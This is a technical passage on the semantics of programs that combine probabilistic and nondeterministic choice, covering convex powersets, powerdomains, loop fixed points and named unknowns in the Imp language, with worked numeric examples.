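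There is also a practical argument for convexity. A scheduler that can pick either of two behaviours can presumably also toss a biased coin to decide between them. *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability* (Mio and Vignudelli, 2020) traces this argument to Roberto Segala. Gürtler and Kaminski's nflip command has this kind of randomised choice built in.

### A composition by hand

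The runway example is small enough to work through. After one step, the set of possible distributions has two corners: 1/2 short + 1/2 on if the driver goes slow, and 1/4 short + 3/4 on if the driver goes fast. The second step has two corners for each position the vehicle might be in. Bonchi and colleagues proved that it is enough to combine corners with corners and then fill in the mixtures. This leaves 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 cases, with the final probabilities in sixteenths:

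| First speed | Next speed if short of the runway | Next speed if on the runway | Short | On | Across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | slow | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| slow | slow | fast | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| slow | fast | slow | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| slow | fast | fast | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| fast | slow | slow | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| fast | slow | fast | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| fast | fast | slow | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| fast | fast | fast | 1 | 6 | 9 |

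In the sixth row, for example, the vehicle ends up on the runway with probability 1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · 1/4 = 5/16. Two rows give the same distribution, which is a mixture of others, so the final set has six corners. The set is a hexagon when drawn in a triangle with corners "short", "on" and "across". The probability of being on the runway ranges from 5/16 to 10/16, which matches the bounds of 0.3125 and 0.625 from the backward calculation.

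Sequencing picks e(x) separately for each x, so it always models a driver who sees where the vehicle is before choosing the next speed. A driver who commits to both speeds in advance can use only the four rows in which the second and third columns match, which is why that driver could not get above 0.5. The convex powerset cannot describe this driver by sequencing the two steps. It is not commutative for the same reason, since moving a choice before a coin toss prevents the chooser from seeing the result of the toss.

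### Seven equations

We can also reason about such programs by algebra, without computing any sets. Three equations govern each kind of choice:

| | Nondeterministic choice | Probabilistic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | x or x = x | px + (1 − p)x = x |
| Order | x or y = y or x | px + (1 − p)y = (1 − p)y + px |
| Grouping | (x or y) or z = x or (y or z) | p(qx + (1 − q)y) + (1 − p)z = pqx + (1 − pq)(ry + (1 − r)z), where r = p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) |

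The seventh connects the two kinds:

p(x or y) + (1 − p)z = (px + (1 − p)z) or (py + (1 − p)z).

A structure that obeys all seven equations is called a convex semilattice. Bonchi and colleagues proved that these equations axiomatise the convex powerset, which means that two expressions describe the same convex set exactly when they can be proved equal using the equations. Convexity needs no equation of its own because it follows from these seven, as the calculation with the ignored coin shows.

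To compare two programs, we use the seventh equation to move every "or" to the outside, and then compare their corners. For example, Bonchi and colleagues use the expression 1/2 (x or y) + 1/2 (1/3 y + 2/3 z). Distributing and collecting terms gives (1/2 x + 1/6 y + 1/3 z) or (2/3 y + 1/3 z), so the set is the line segment between those two points.

The equations also hold for ordinary numbers if "or" means the larger of two numbers. For example, 1/2 · max(x, y) + 1/2 z equals max(1/2 x + 1/2 z, 1/2 y + 1/2 z). They also hold if "or" means the smaller of two numbers, and for intervals if "or" takes the lowest and highest endpoints. In *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2018) derive three ways of testing a program from these three structures, which give the greatest probability of passing a test, the smallest,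 or both. A verifier that needs only the worst case can therefore work backwards with one number per state instead of building a hexagon.

Under exact equality, flip(0.5) and flip(0.501) are different programs, even though their probabilities are almost the same. Mio and Vignudelli therefore extend the seven equations to statements that two programs are within some distance of each other. To define the distance between two convex sets, they measure how far each distribution in either set is from the nearest distribution in the other, and take the largest of these values.

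### What the added mixtures change

Adding mixtures of the distributions in a set never changes its lower or upper expectation, because the expected value of a mixture lies between those of its parts. Requiring the set to be convex therefore doesn't change the bounds that a verifier reports.

Convexity does matter for questions about repeated runs. Suppose a device is wired either to always output a or to always output b. Two runs of the same device must agree. But the convex set for its output also contains 1/2 a + 1/2 b, and two independent samples from that distribution disagree half the time. The set for a single run therefore no longer shows that the wiring is fixed.

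The same problem arises in program logics. Zilberstein and colleagues want a rule that if a condition holds for each of two options, it also holds when an adversary picks between them. The rule would be unsound for a condition such as "the output is certainly a, or it is certainly b", which is true under either option but false for an even mixture of the two. To make the rule sound, they leave "either … or …" and "there is a value such that …" out of their language for stating conditions.

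### Sets of distributions or distributions over sets

The distribution over sets, so far an intermediate step, is a good model in its own right when chance determines how much we know. Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey answer yes, 30% answer no and 10% don't reply. The distribution is 0.6 {yes} + 0.3 {no} + 0.1 {yes, no}, and the true share of yes lies between 60% and 70%. Ellsberg's urn, 1/3 {red} + 2/3 {green, blue}, has the same form. Goy and Petrişan's law converts both into credal sets without losing any of the bounds.

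A set of distributions is needed when one unknown affects several probabilities together. Suppose a factory buys all its valves from a single supplier, but nobody knows which of two suppliers it is. One supplier's valves are cracked 10% of the time and never leak; the other's leak 20% of the time and are never cracked. The tightest distribution over sets that allows for both suppliers is 0.8 {sound} + 0.1 {sound, leaking} + 0.1 {cracked, leaking}. But it also allows 80% sound, 10% cracked and 10% leaking valves, which neither supplier nor any mixture of the two could produce. A set of distributions with one corner for each supplier excludes this case. Modelling the driver on the runway also requires a set of distributions, because the choice of speed changes the odds of advancing.

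Converting in the other direction, from a set of distributions to a distribution over sets, fails because the result depends on how many times we list each distribution. The obvious method is to draw once from each distribution and collect the results. A set containing one fair coin gives 1/2 {heads} + 1/2 {tails}. If we list the same coin twice, the set has not changed, but we draw twice and get 1/4 {heads} + 1/2 {heads, tails} + 1/4 {tails}.

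The method does work for multisets, which are collections that count repeats, because a multiset with one coin differs from a multiset with two. *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets* (Jacobs, 2021) develops this distributive law and gives four equivalent definitions of it. The law suits problems such as finding which collection of faces turns up when a handful of different dice are thrown together. It does not model an unknown choice, because every die is thrown, whereas a scheduler picks only one distribution from a set.

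## What does a loop mean when its choices are partly unknown?

The convex powerset, which gives each program a convex set of distributions, handles any program with a fixed number of steps. A loop may run for any number of passes, so we have to define its meaning as a limit. We cut the loop off after n passes, work out the meaning of the shortened program (the nth unrolling), and let n grow. This requires an order on sets of distributions that determines when one set is a better approximation than another.

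### Approximating a loop

Here is a loop without any unknowns:

```
x = 0
while flip(1/2):
    x = x + 1
return x
```

The symbol ⊥ ("bottom") stands for a run that has not returned anything. If we cut the loop off after a given number of coin tosses, we get these distributions:

| Tosses allowed | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
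| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Each extra toss moves some probability from ⊥ to a proper result and never moves any back. We say that a distribution q is above p if q gives every proper result at least as much probability as p. The limit of the rows gives x = n probability 1/2^(n+1) and leaves none on ⊥. Any probability left on ⊥ in the limit would be the probability that the loop never ends.

A loop should mean the same as "test the condition and, if it holds, run the body and then the loop again". For a loop that does nothing forever, any result satisfies this equation, so we also use the order to choose one. The limit of the unrollings is the lowest solution in the order, called the least fixed point. Here it is ⊥ with probability 1.

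### Three orders on sets

With nondeterministic choices, each unrolling gives a set of distributions. A powerdomain is a collection of such sets with an order on them, and there are three standard orders. Set B is above set A:

- in the lower order, if every member of A has some member of B above it;
- in the upper order, if every member of B is above some member of A;
- in the convex order, if both conditions hold.

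The orders differ in what they record about non-termination. Take a program that returns a, one that nondeterministically either returns a or runs forever, and one that always runs forever. Each order preserves different information about the probability of returning a:

| Program | Lower order | Upper order | Convex order |
|---|---|---|---|
| return a | at most 1 | at least 1 | exactly 1 |
| return a, or run forever | at most 1 | at least 0 | from 0 to 1 |
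| run forever | at most 0 | at least 0 | exactly 0 |

The lower order treats the first two programs as equal because it ignores non-termination that a scheduler could avoid. The upper order treats the last two as equal. Apt and Plotkin explain in *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* that a program that might run forever cannot guarantee any result, so all such programs are equally bad. *An Adequacy Theorem Between Mixed Powerdomains and Probabilistic Concurrency* (Neves, 2024) links the lower order with what may happen under at least one scheduler and the upper order with what must happen under all of them. A verifier that proves guarantees against a demonic scheduler therefore needs the upper order.

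The names are confusing because the lower order goes with upper probabilities and the upper order with lower probabilities. The name "convex" is confusing too, since all three powerdomains for mixed choice use convex sets, which contain all mixtures of their elements.

### Three closure conditions

Zilberstein and colleagues use the upper order in the semantics for their logic of demonic programs. The semantics assigns each program a non-empty set of distributions over its results and ⊥. This set must be convex, upward closed and topologically closed. Sequencing fails without convexity, as the example of the ignored coin showed.

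An upward-closed set contains every distribution above any of its members. Suppose a program returns a with probability 0.9 and otherwise runs forever. Its set contains every distribution that assigns at least 0.9 to a, including 0.9 a + 0.1 b, even though the program never returns b. Without upward closure, "run forever" and "return a, or run forever" would have different sets, each above the other, and a loop could have several lowest solutions. With upward closure, one set is above another exactly when the other contains it. Unrolling the loop once more can only shrink the set, and the loop's meaning is the intersection of the sets for all its unrollings.

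The drawback is that the semantics cannot distinguish running forever from returning an arbitrary result. This does not affect proofs that a program ends with probability 1, because such a program has no probability on ⊥ to reassign. Lower probabilities of proper results don't change either, since moving probability away from ⊥ never makes a proper result less likely.

A random walk from the same paper illustrates the intersection. While x is positive, a fair coin decides whether x goes down by 1 or an opponent resets it to any number from 1 to 5. The opponent's best strategy is always to reset it to 5. Even then, five decreases in a row end the loop, and the chance of that is 1/32, so the loop is still running after 5n passes with probability at most (31/32)^n. Each unrolling allows every distribution that gives x = 0 at least a certain probability. This minimum rises towards 1 as the loop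 is unrolled further, so the only distribution in all of the sets is the one where x is certain to be 0.

A set of distributions is topologically closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. We take the limit of each proper result's probability separately and put any missing probability on ⊥. Apt and Plotkin show what can go wrong without such a condition. Their example is a sequence of sets that starts with all the natural numbers and then removes 0, then 1, and so on. The intersection of these sets is empty, so it describes a program that neither returns anything nor runs forever. McIver and Morgan proved that this cannot happen with closed sets of distributions.

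But closure rules out a command that always ends and returns any natural number. In the limit, the distributions "certainly 0", "certainly 1", "certainly 2" and so on give each number probability 0, so ⊥ gets probability 1. The set must therefore contain "certainly ⊥", and upward closure then adds every other distribution. Zilberstein and colleagues accept this limitation, and their choice command takes a finite list of options.

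### An unlimited menu

In the random walk, from position k the loop ends before the next reset with probability 1/2^k. If the opponent could reset x to any positive whole number, this would amount to choosing a probability from the infinite list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A simpler loop illustrates this: on every pass, an opponent picks a probability from such a list, and the loop ends on that pass with that probability.

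If the menu is finite and its smallest entry is s, the opponent's best strategy is always to pick s. The loop is then still running after n passes with probability (1 − s)^n, which tends to 0. The table gives the lower probability that the loop has ended:

| Smallest entry on the menu | 10 passes | 100 passes | 10,000 passes | No limit on passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 1 |
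| 1/8 | 0.737 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 1/1024 | 0.010 | 0.093 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| none (unlimited menu) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the unlimited menu, the opponent can pick 1/1024 on the first pass, 1/2048 on the second, and keep halving. These probabilities add up to 1/512, so the loop ends with probability at most 1/512. Starting with a smaller entry makes the total as small as the opponent likes, though never exactly 0, so the lower probability of ending is 0. Every finite menu gives a lower probability of 1, so the limit of the finite answers is 1 instead of the correct 0.

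This relies on the opponent making a new choice on each pass. If the opponent must pick one entry before the loop starts and keep it, the loop ends with probability 1 whichever entry they pick. The bottom right entry of the table then becomes 1, and the others stay the same. The limit along the bottom row is now wrong, because the lower probability is 0 after any finite number of passes but 1 for the whole loop. Topologically closed sets give 0 in both cases, which is exact when the opponent chooses on each pass but only a trivial lower bound when the opponent chooses once.

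### Apt and Plotkin's theorem

Apt and Plotkin studied the second kind of failure in 1986, in programs without probabilities. One of their examples, which they took from Edsger Dijkstra, is essentially this:

```
started = false
while not started or y > 0:
    if started then y = y - 1
    else y = any natural number; started = true
```

This loop always ends, because once y has the value k, the loop needs only k more passes. But before the program chooses y, no number of passes is enough for every possible k. Every unrolling therefore leaves "not finished" as a possible outcome, and so does the limit of the unrollings. The general reason is that a program with no infinite run can still have no limit on the length of its runs, as Birkedal, Bizjak and Schwinghammer (2013) explain in *Step-Indexed Relational Reasoning for Countable Nondeterminism*.

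The solution is to keep iterating past the limit. All the finite unrollings together show that the loop ends from every state in which y has been chosen, and one more pass shows that it also ends from the start. Apt and Plotkin number these later stages with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and prove that their semantics matches what programs do when run.

Their theorem concerns continuity. An operation is continuous if applying it to the limit of a sequence of approximations gives the same answer as applying it to each approximation and then taking the limit. Suppose a semantics builds programs from continuous operations and defines loops as least fixed points. Apt and Plotkin proved that if the language lets programs pick any natural number, no continuous map can recover from this semantics exactly which programs behave differently when run. Zilberstein and colleagues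 summarise this as ruling out any semantics that both allows unbounded choice and determines whether programs terminate. That summary is too strong, since Apt and Plotkin themselves define such a semantics by giving up continuity.

Unbounded choice arises naturally in concurrent programs. For example, a loop might either add 1 to x or stop on each pass. Under a fair scheduler, meaning one that never skips an option forever, the loop always ends, and x can be any natural number. Without the fairness assumption, the loop may also run forever, so a semantics with closed sets correctly includes ⊥.

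### Expected values instead of sets

We can also describe a program by a map that takes each payoff on its results to the lowest or highest expected value over the set. Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)*, calls such maps previsions. He requires that multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies its value by the same number, and that the map is continuous.

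The map for a single distribution is linear, so the value of two payoffs together is the sum of their values. A map of lowest values is superlinear, meaning the combined value is at least the sum. A map of highest values is sublinear, meaning the combined value is at most the sum. On Ellsberg's urn, a bet that pays 6 on green and a bet that pays 6 on blue are each worth from 0 to 4. Together they are worth exactly 4, which is at least the sum of their lowest values, 0, and at most the sum of their highest values, 8.

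Goubault-Larrecq pictures each distribution as a straight line. Taking the highest line at each point gives a convex curve, and we can recover the set by collecting every line that never goes above that curve. When the map gives lowest values instead, we collect every distribution whose expected values are never below the map's. In the urn example, the lower probabilities of red (1/3) and of "green or blue" (2/3) fix the probability of red and leave the split between green and blue open, which gives back the whole credal set. Goubault-Larrecq proves that, under mild topological assumptions, suitably closed convex sets and previsions match one to one. The 2017 version of the paper contained a faulty proof, which the revision repairs in a slightly less general form. Goubault-Larrecq found no other paper that the mistake seemed to affect.

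The convex order needs both maps. If L gives lowest values and U highest values, then for any payoffs f and g they must satisfy

L(f + g) ≤ L(f) + U(g) ≤ U(f + g).

For the bets on green and blue, this reads 4 ≤ 0 + 4 ≤ 4.

Adje, Bouissou and colleagues note in *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs* that a semantics based only on lower probabilities of events cannot even define sequencing. In the factory example, the unknown supplier sends either 10% cracked valves or 20% leaking ones. Suppose the next step always fails if the valve is cracked, and fails with probability 1/2 if it leaks. It then fails with probability 0.1 whichever supplier the factory uses. But the lower probabilities of events also allow a supply with 10% cracked and 10% leaking valves, for which the next step fails with probability 0.15.

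Adje and colleagues use previsions to analyse software that processes sensor readings in a loop. In their main example, each reading is uniformly distributed between −A and A, where A is an unknown number up to 0.2 that may change from one reading to the next. (They call the map of highest values an "upper" prevision, whereas Goubault-Larrecq calls it "lower", after the powerdomain.)

Keimel and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, prove that sets and maps match for all three orders. They use distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the missing probability representing ⊥. They also prove that two descriptions of a program are equivalent. One maps a starting state forwards to a set of distributions over results, and the other maps a payoff on the results backwards to its value at the start. A verifier can therefore work backwards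 through longer and longer unrollings of a loop, as in the runway example.

### Choices made by the scheduler

In a concurrent program, nondeterminism can enter at every step, because the scheduler decides which process moves next. Zilberstein, Silva and Tassarotti (2024), in *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic*, give an example with no choice command at all, in which flip returns 1 or 0:

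```
process 1:   x = flip(1/2); y = 0
process 2:   y = 1
```

The scheduler can run the coin toss first and read x. If x is 1, it runs y = 0 and then y = 1; if x is 0, it runs them in the opposite order. So y always ends up equal to x, although neither process copies one variable to the other.

With concurrency, a map from starting states to sets of distributions is also no longer enough to describe a program. The programs "x = 2" and "x = 1, then x = x + 1" both leave x equal to 2 when run alone. Alongside a process that sets x to 5, the first can end with 2 or 5, while the second can also end with 6. A semantics therefore has to keep the intermediate steps until the other running processes are specified.

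*Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (Zilberstein, Gorla and Silva, 2025) represents a program as a diagram of actions and tests. The diagram records which actions must come before which others, and labels each action with a formula for the test results it requires. An unfinished part of a loop appears as ⊥, and each further unrolling replaces ⊥ with more of the diagram. They consider every order in which the actions could run only at the end, when they convert the diagram into a convex set of distributions. For programs without parallel processes, the result agrees with the earlier semantics for demonic programs. Previous models that combined randomness with concurrency covered only loops with a fixed limit on the number of passes, which excluded many randomised protocols that avoid deadlock with probability 1 but have no such limit.

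Neves proves, for all three orders, that a semantics of this general kind agrees with running the program step by step under a scheduler whose choices can depend on past steps and on coin tosses. It follows that if a program ends with probability greater than 1/2 under every scheduler, an exhaustive search can confirm it, even though there are uncountably many schedulers. The demonic case is the hardest, and Neves proves it with a generalisation of König's lemma, which says that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite path. If the scheduler has only finitely many options at each step, and the program ends with probability greater than 1/2 under every scheduler, then some fixed number of steps is enough for the probability to pass 1/2 under all of them. No such number exists when the opponent picks one exit probability from the unlimited menu and keeps it.

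## When do two unknown choices count as the same choice?

Whether the loop with the unlimited menu ends with probability 1 depends on whether the opponent makes one choice or a new one on every pass. The text of a program does not always show which the programmer meant. A choice command in a function that runs twice, or in both branches of an if, may stand for one unknown or for several. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton traced the trouble with commutativity to this ambiguity. Their solution develops the idea of naming each unknown, which was suggested at the Birmingham meeting.

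### One unknown or two

Suppose a shop tosses a fair coin to decide which of two couriers will carry a parcel. A courier delivers the parcel if their depot is working and loses it otherwise, and nobody knows whether the depots are working. Call the outcome red if the parcel arrives, green if the first courier loses it and blue if the second does. If the couriers share a depot, there is one unknown:

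```
x = knight()
z = flip(1/2)
if z then (if x then red else green)
     else (if x then red else blue)
```

Here knight() is Liell-Cock and Staton's draw from a fresh urn. If each courier has a separate depot, there are two unknowns:

```
x = knight()
y = knight()
z = flip(1/2)
if z then (if x then red else green)
     else (if y then red else blue)
```

In the first program, the parcel certainly arrives if x is true. If x is false, it is lost, and green and blue have probability 1/2 each. The credal set is the line between those two points. The second program has four cases:

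| x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| false | true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In a triangle with corners red, green and blue, these four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the first program's line is one of its diagonals. In both programs, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 1/2. The programs differ on questions that involve more than one colour. For example, a bet that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue has an expected value of 0 with one depot, but anywhere from −5 to 5 with two.

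### Two requirements that conflict

Liell-Cock and Staton want a language in which people can build and rearrange programs piece by piece. They set two requirements:

- **Swapping and dropping.** Swapping two steps that do not use each other's results changes nothing, and neither does deleting a step whose result is never used.
- **Hoisting.** If both branches of an if begin with the same step, moving that step in front of the if changes nothing.

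With the first requirement, a program can be drawn as boxes joined by wires, and the order of two unconnected boxes doesn't matter. The corresponding fact in probability theory is Fubini's theorem, by which the order of integration doesn't matter. The requirement is reasonable only if steps can't overwrite each other's variables, and in this language they can't. Hoisting follows from the usual rules for reasoning about `if`.

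Both requirements look harmless, but together they turn the program with one unknown into the program with two:

1. Swap the first two lines, so that the coin toss comes first.
2. Use hoisting in reverse to move x = knight() into both branches.
3. In the second branch, call the variable y instead of x. The name of a local variable makes no difference.
4. Add an unused y = knight() to the first branch and an unused x = knight() to the second.
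5. Both branches now begin with x = knight() and y = knight(), so hoist both lines.
6. Move the coin toss back below them.

Any semantics that meets both requirements must therefore treat the two programs as equal, even though one describes a line and the other a quadrilateral. The ambiguity arises at step 2, after which the program has a knight() call in each branch and the text doesn't show whether the two calls draw from the same urn.

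The convex powerset avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy the swapping rule used in step 1. With the unknown first, the set has two corners. With the coin first, sequencing picks one member of {red, green} after heads and one member of {red, blue} after tails, which gives all four corners of the quadrilateral. The other five steps are valid in the convex powerset and leave the quadrilateral unchanged. Liell-Cock and Staton note that this failure of swapping appears to contradict a lemma published in 2008 that the convex powerset monad is commutative.

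A short piece of algebra leads to the same conflict. Write "x or y" for an unnamed choice, as before, and suppose that a choice can be swapped with a coin toss:

```
x or y
  = 1/2 (x or y) + 1/2 (x or y)           add an ignored coin
  = 1/2 (x or y) + 1/2 (y or x)           "or" has no order
  = (1/2 x + 1/2 y) or (1/2 y + 1/2 x)    swap the coin and the choice
  = 1/2 x + 1/2 y                         both options are the same
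```

The unknown choice has become a fair coin. The convex powerset rules out the third line. A better distributive law would not necessarily help, because using one to combine two commutative monads can still produce a monad that is not commutative, as happens with indexed valuations, the weighted lists that Varacca and Winskel use.

### Putting names on the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by writing knight(a) instead of knight(), where a is a name. Two choices are the same unknown exactly when they have the same name. After step 2, the program with one depot has knight(a) in both branches. Step 3 can still change the variable from x to y, but the second branch still uses a. Steps 4 to 6 can add a choice named b, but nothing in the program will depend on it. Getting the program with two depots would require replacing a with b in one branch, which no rule allows.

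The meaning of a program is now a function from settings to distributions over results, where a setting makes every name either true or false. The table above shows this function for two depots, with names in place of x and y. The table for one depot has two rows. We recover the credal set by taking all mixtures of the rows.

The settings are fixed before the program starts. The program can read them any number of times, but no coin toss can change them. The rule against combining idempotent operations does not rule out this kind of choice, which looks up a fixed setting. The algebra above now fails on its second line, because "x if a, otherwise y" is not the same as "y if a, otherwise x". The two agree only if we also swap true and false for a everywhere in the program.

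For any fixed set of names, these functions form an ordinary monad, which programmers call a reader monad combined with distributions. It is commutative and obeys hoisting. The remaining problem is that if two people write programs separately and both happen to call an unknown "a", an ordinary monad would treat the two as the same unknown.

Liell-Cock and Staton therefore attach to each program a grade, which is the set of names it uses. Suppose a program t with names A runs first and returns x, and a program u with names B runs next. The combined program uses the disjoint union of A and B, which keeps two copies of any name that appears in both. If s is a setting of A and s′ a setting of B, the combined program has the distribution

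sum over x of t(s)(x) · u(x)(s′).

A graded monad is a monad with this kind of bookkeeping. Return has the empty set as its grade, sequencing combines the grades, and the monad laws hold once the grades are matched up. Unlike two steps in sequence, the two branches of an if have the same grade and read the same setting, so a name that appears in both is a single unknown. If one branch uses fewer names, we can add the missing ones to its grade without changing its credal set.

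### Tighter bounds

The formula for sequencing is almost the same as the one for the convex powerset, except that the convex powerset lets us choose a distribution e(x) separately for each intermediate result x, whereas here the same s′ applies to every x. Liell-Cock and Staton's first main theorem follows from this. If we combine two programs using names and then compute the credal set, the result is always contained in the set we get by computing each program's credal set first and combining those with the convex powerset.

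Named choices can give fewer cases than the convex powerset. If the first program has j settings and m possible results, and the second has k settings, then names give j · k cases and the convex powerset gives j · k^m. For the couriers, the first program is the coin toss, so j = 1, m = 2 and k = 2, which makes two cases with names and four with the convex powerset. On the runway, the driver has two speeds at each of two steps, and the vehicle may be in two places after the first step, so there are four cases with names and eight with the convex powerset. In those four cases, the driver chooses both speeds before setting off. Named choices can therefore describe this driver by sequencing two steps, which the convex powerset could not do, and they give the correct maximum collision probability of 0.5.

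For a driver who watches the road, the correct maximum is still the convex powerset's 0.625, so the theorem does not imply that names are the better model of every driver.

### Why not discard the names afterwards?

Names carry more information than the credal set. For example, "red if a, otherwise green" and "green if a, otherwise red" have the same credal set, the line from red to green, but their functions differ. It would be simpler to treat the two as equal and keep only the information that affects the bounds.

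Liell-Cock and Staton's second main theorem rules this out. Treating any more programs as equal would either equate programs with different credal sets or break one of the requirements. The proof puts each program inside a larger one. Toss a fair coin, and on heads run the program, while on tails return the setting of a itself. The corners of the two credal sets are now different:

| Program run on heads | Corner when a is true | Corner when a is false |
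|---|---|---|
| red if a, otherwise green | 1/2 red + 1/2 "true" | 1/2 green + 1/2 "false" |
| green if a, otherwise red | 1/2 green + 1/2 "true" | 1/2 red + 1/2 "false" |

The half of the probability that comes from tails identifies the setting at each corner of the credal set, so we can tell from the set what the program does under each setting. The same construction distinguishes any two programs whose functions differ. A semantics that equated the original two programs would also have to equate the larger programs built from them, which have different credal sets.

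Liell-Cock and Staton also consider two ways to forget the names in programs that take an input. The first is to call two programs equal if, for each input, some renaming makes them agree. This leads back to the convex powerset and breaks the swapping rule. The second is to require a single renaming that works for every input. This breaks hoisting, because the two branches of an `if` could each be simplified with a different renaming, which would lose the connection between the branches.

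### Imp

In their 2026 paper, Liell-Cock and Staton turned the theory into a small language called Imp, which is a library for the programming language Haskell. Haskell's compiler checks the type of every expression before a program runs, and the type of an Imp program includes its list of names. The type has one name for the program with a shared depot and two for the program with separate depots, so a reader can count a model's unknowns without studying the code.

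The same name may appear in both branches of an if. If it appears twice in a row on the same path, the compiler stops with an error message that gives the duplicate name. Such a program could mean two things, and they lead to different answers. Take two draws that each give true or false, and ask how likely they are to differ:

| What the two draws have in common | Highest probability that they differ |
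|---|---|
| They are the same draw, used twice | 0 |
| They are two tosses of one coin with an unknown bias | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Using a name twice could mean either of the first two rows. A programmer who wants the first row can draw once and reuse the variable. The third row takes two names. The second row, which describes a sensor with a fixed but unknown error rate, is harder to express because a name stands for one unknown outcome, not for an unknown bias that stays the same over many tosses. One way to approximate it is to make the unknown choice from a finite list of biases, then toss a coin with the chosen bias twice.

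Imp has a command for a coin whose bias lies within known limits. The command interval(a, 0.6, 0.9), to simplify the Haskell notation, lets the name a decide between flip(0.6) and flip(0.9), and the mixtures of the two cover every bias in between. Liell-Cock and Staton use it for a robot that has to get from a starting point to a goal by way of a middle point. The robot makes two moves, each of which takes it one place forward with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The moves have different names, so there are four settings. Two of them give the same distribution, because it makes no difference which move has the higher probability of success:

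| Probability that a move succeeds | Ends at the goal | Ends in the middle | Ends at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for both moves | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for one move, 0.9 for the other | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 for both moves | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The robot therefore reaches the goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81, and the credal set is a triangle.

In a larger model, somebody else may have written the code for a single move. Liell-Cock and Staton give an example in which the robot can also slip backwards, and the code for one move contains two unknowns, f (forwards) and b (backwards). Calling this code twice would make the names clash. The tag command prevents this by adding a prefix to every name in a piece of code, so the first call uses move1.f and move1.b and the second uses move2.f and move2.b. The caller doesn't need to know the names in the code, because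 the compiler works them out. There are now 16 settings, but only six are corners of the credal set.

Imp could have added such prefixes automatically. Liell-Cock and Staton decided against this because the two branches of an `if` might then receive different prefixes, which would turn the shared depot into two depots without warning.

### What names cost

The modeller now has to decide, for every pair of unknowns, whether they are the same. Giving one unknown two names makes the credal set larger, so the bounds stay valid but may be loose. Giving two unknowns the same name is more serious, because it makes the set smaller and a verifier may then certify an unsafe system. A cautious modeller who is unsure should therefore use different names.

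Giving each move its own name is still not enough if the environment can react to earlier outcomes. Suppose an opponent controls the robot's success probabilities within their limits and wants the robot to end at the middle point, where it might be run over. With a separate name for each move, the opponent can achieve this with probability at most 0.48. An opponent who sees where the robot is after the first move can do better. They set the first probability to 0.6. If the robot reaches the middle, they choose 0.6 again to favor staying there, and if it is still at the start, they choose 0.9 to favor moving forward. The robot then ends in the middle with probability 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.6.

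Names can represent this opponent if the second move has two names, one for each place where the robot might be. The proof of the tighter-bounds theorem generalizes this by copying the second program's names once for every intermediate result, and the answer then matches the convex powerset exactly. But the number of names can grow quickly. If an opponent sees one coin toss after each choice and remembers all of them, a model with n choices needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 names, which is 1,023 for ten choices and over a million for twenty. When the question is only about the robot's final position, one name for each position at each step is enough.

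The other limit is that the compiler needs the full list of names before the program runs. Imp can repeat a move a fixed number of times and generate numbered names automatically. It cannot express the random walk from the previous section, because its unbounded loop needs a new choice on each pass. The underlying theory covers only finitely many outcomes, and Liell-Cock and Staton leave loops for future work. With unlimited unknowns, a credal set may no longer have finitely many corners. Even without loops, k names have 2^k settings, so computing exact bounds can be slow.

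### Designs without names

Other designs don't use names, and each gives up one of the two requirements. Gürtler and Kaminski's noDice gives up swapping, and Sarkis and Zanasi's *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) gives up hoisting.

| Design | Swapping | Hoisting | How to use one unknown in two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| noDice | fails | holds | choose early and keep the result in a variable |
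| Sarkis and Zanasi | holds | fails | keep the result in a variable |
| Imp | holds | holds | use the same name in both branches, or keep the result in a variable |

In noDice, each situation in which a run reaches an nflip() counts as a separate choice, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Gürtler and Kaminski illustrate this with a program that makes one unknown choice, tosses a coin that lands true with probability 2/3, and checks whether the two agree. If the unknown choice comes first, they agree with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin comes first, the range is 0 to 1, because the chooser can copy the coin or contradict it. In Imp, the range is 1/3 to 2/3 in either order. Because order matters in noDice, Gürtler and Kaminski had to specify that the parts of a pair and the arguments of a function run from left to right.

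This suits an opponent who reacts, such as the driver on the runway, because one nflip() in the code for a move covers every position and time step. For an unknown that is fixed from the start, the programmer has to put the nflip() at the top and pass its result to every piece of code that needs it. Gürtler and Kaminski point out that this can also slow the analysis by hiding structure that their tool relies on. Translating in the other direction, so that fixed unknowns replace choices that vary with the situation, may need a separate unknown for every situation and so make the program exponentially larger. The more convenient design therefore depends on whether most of the unknowns in a model vary with the situation.

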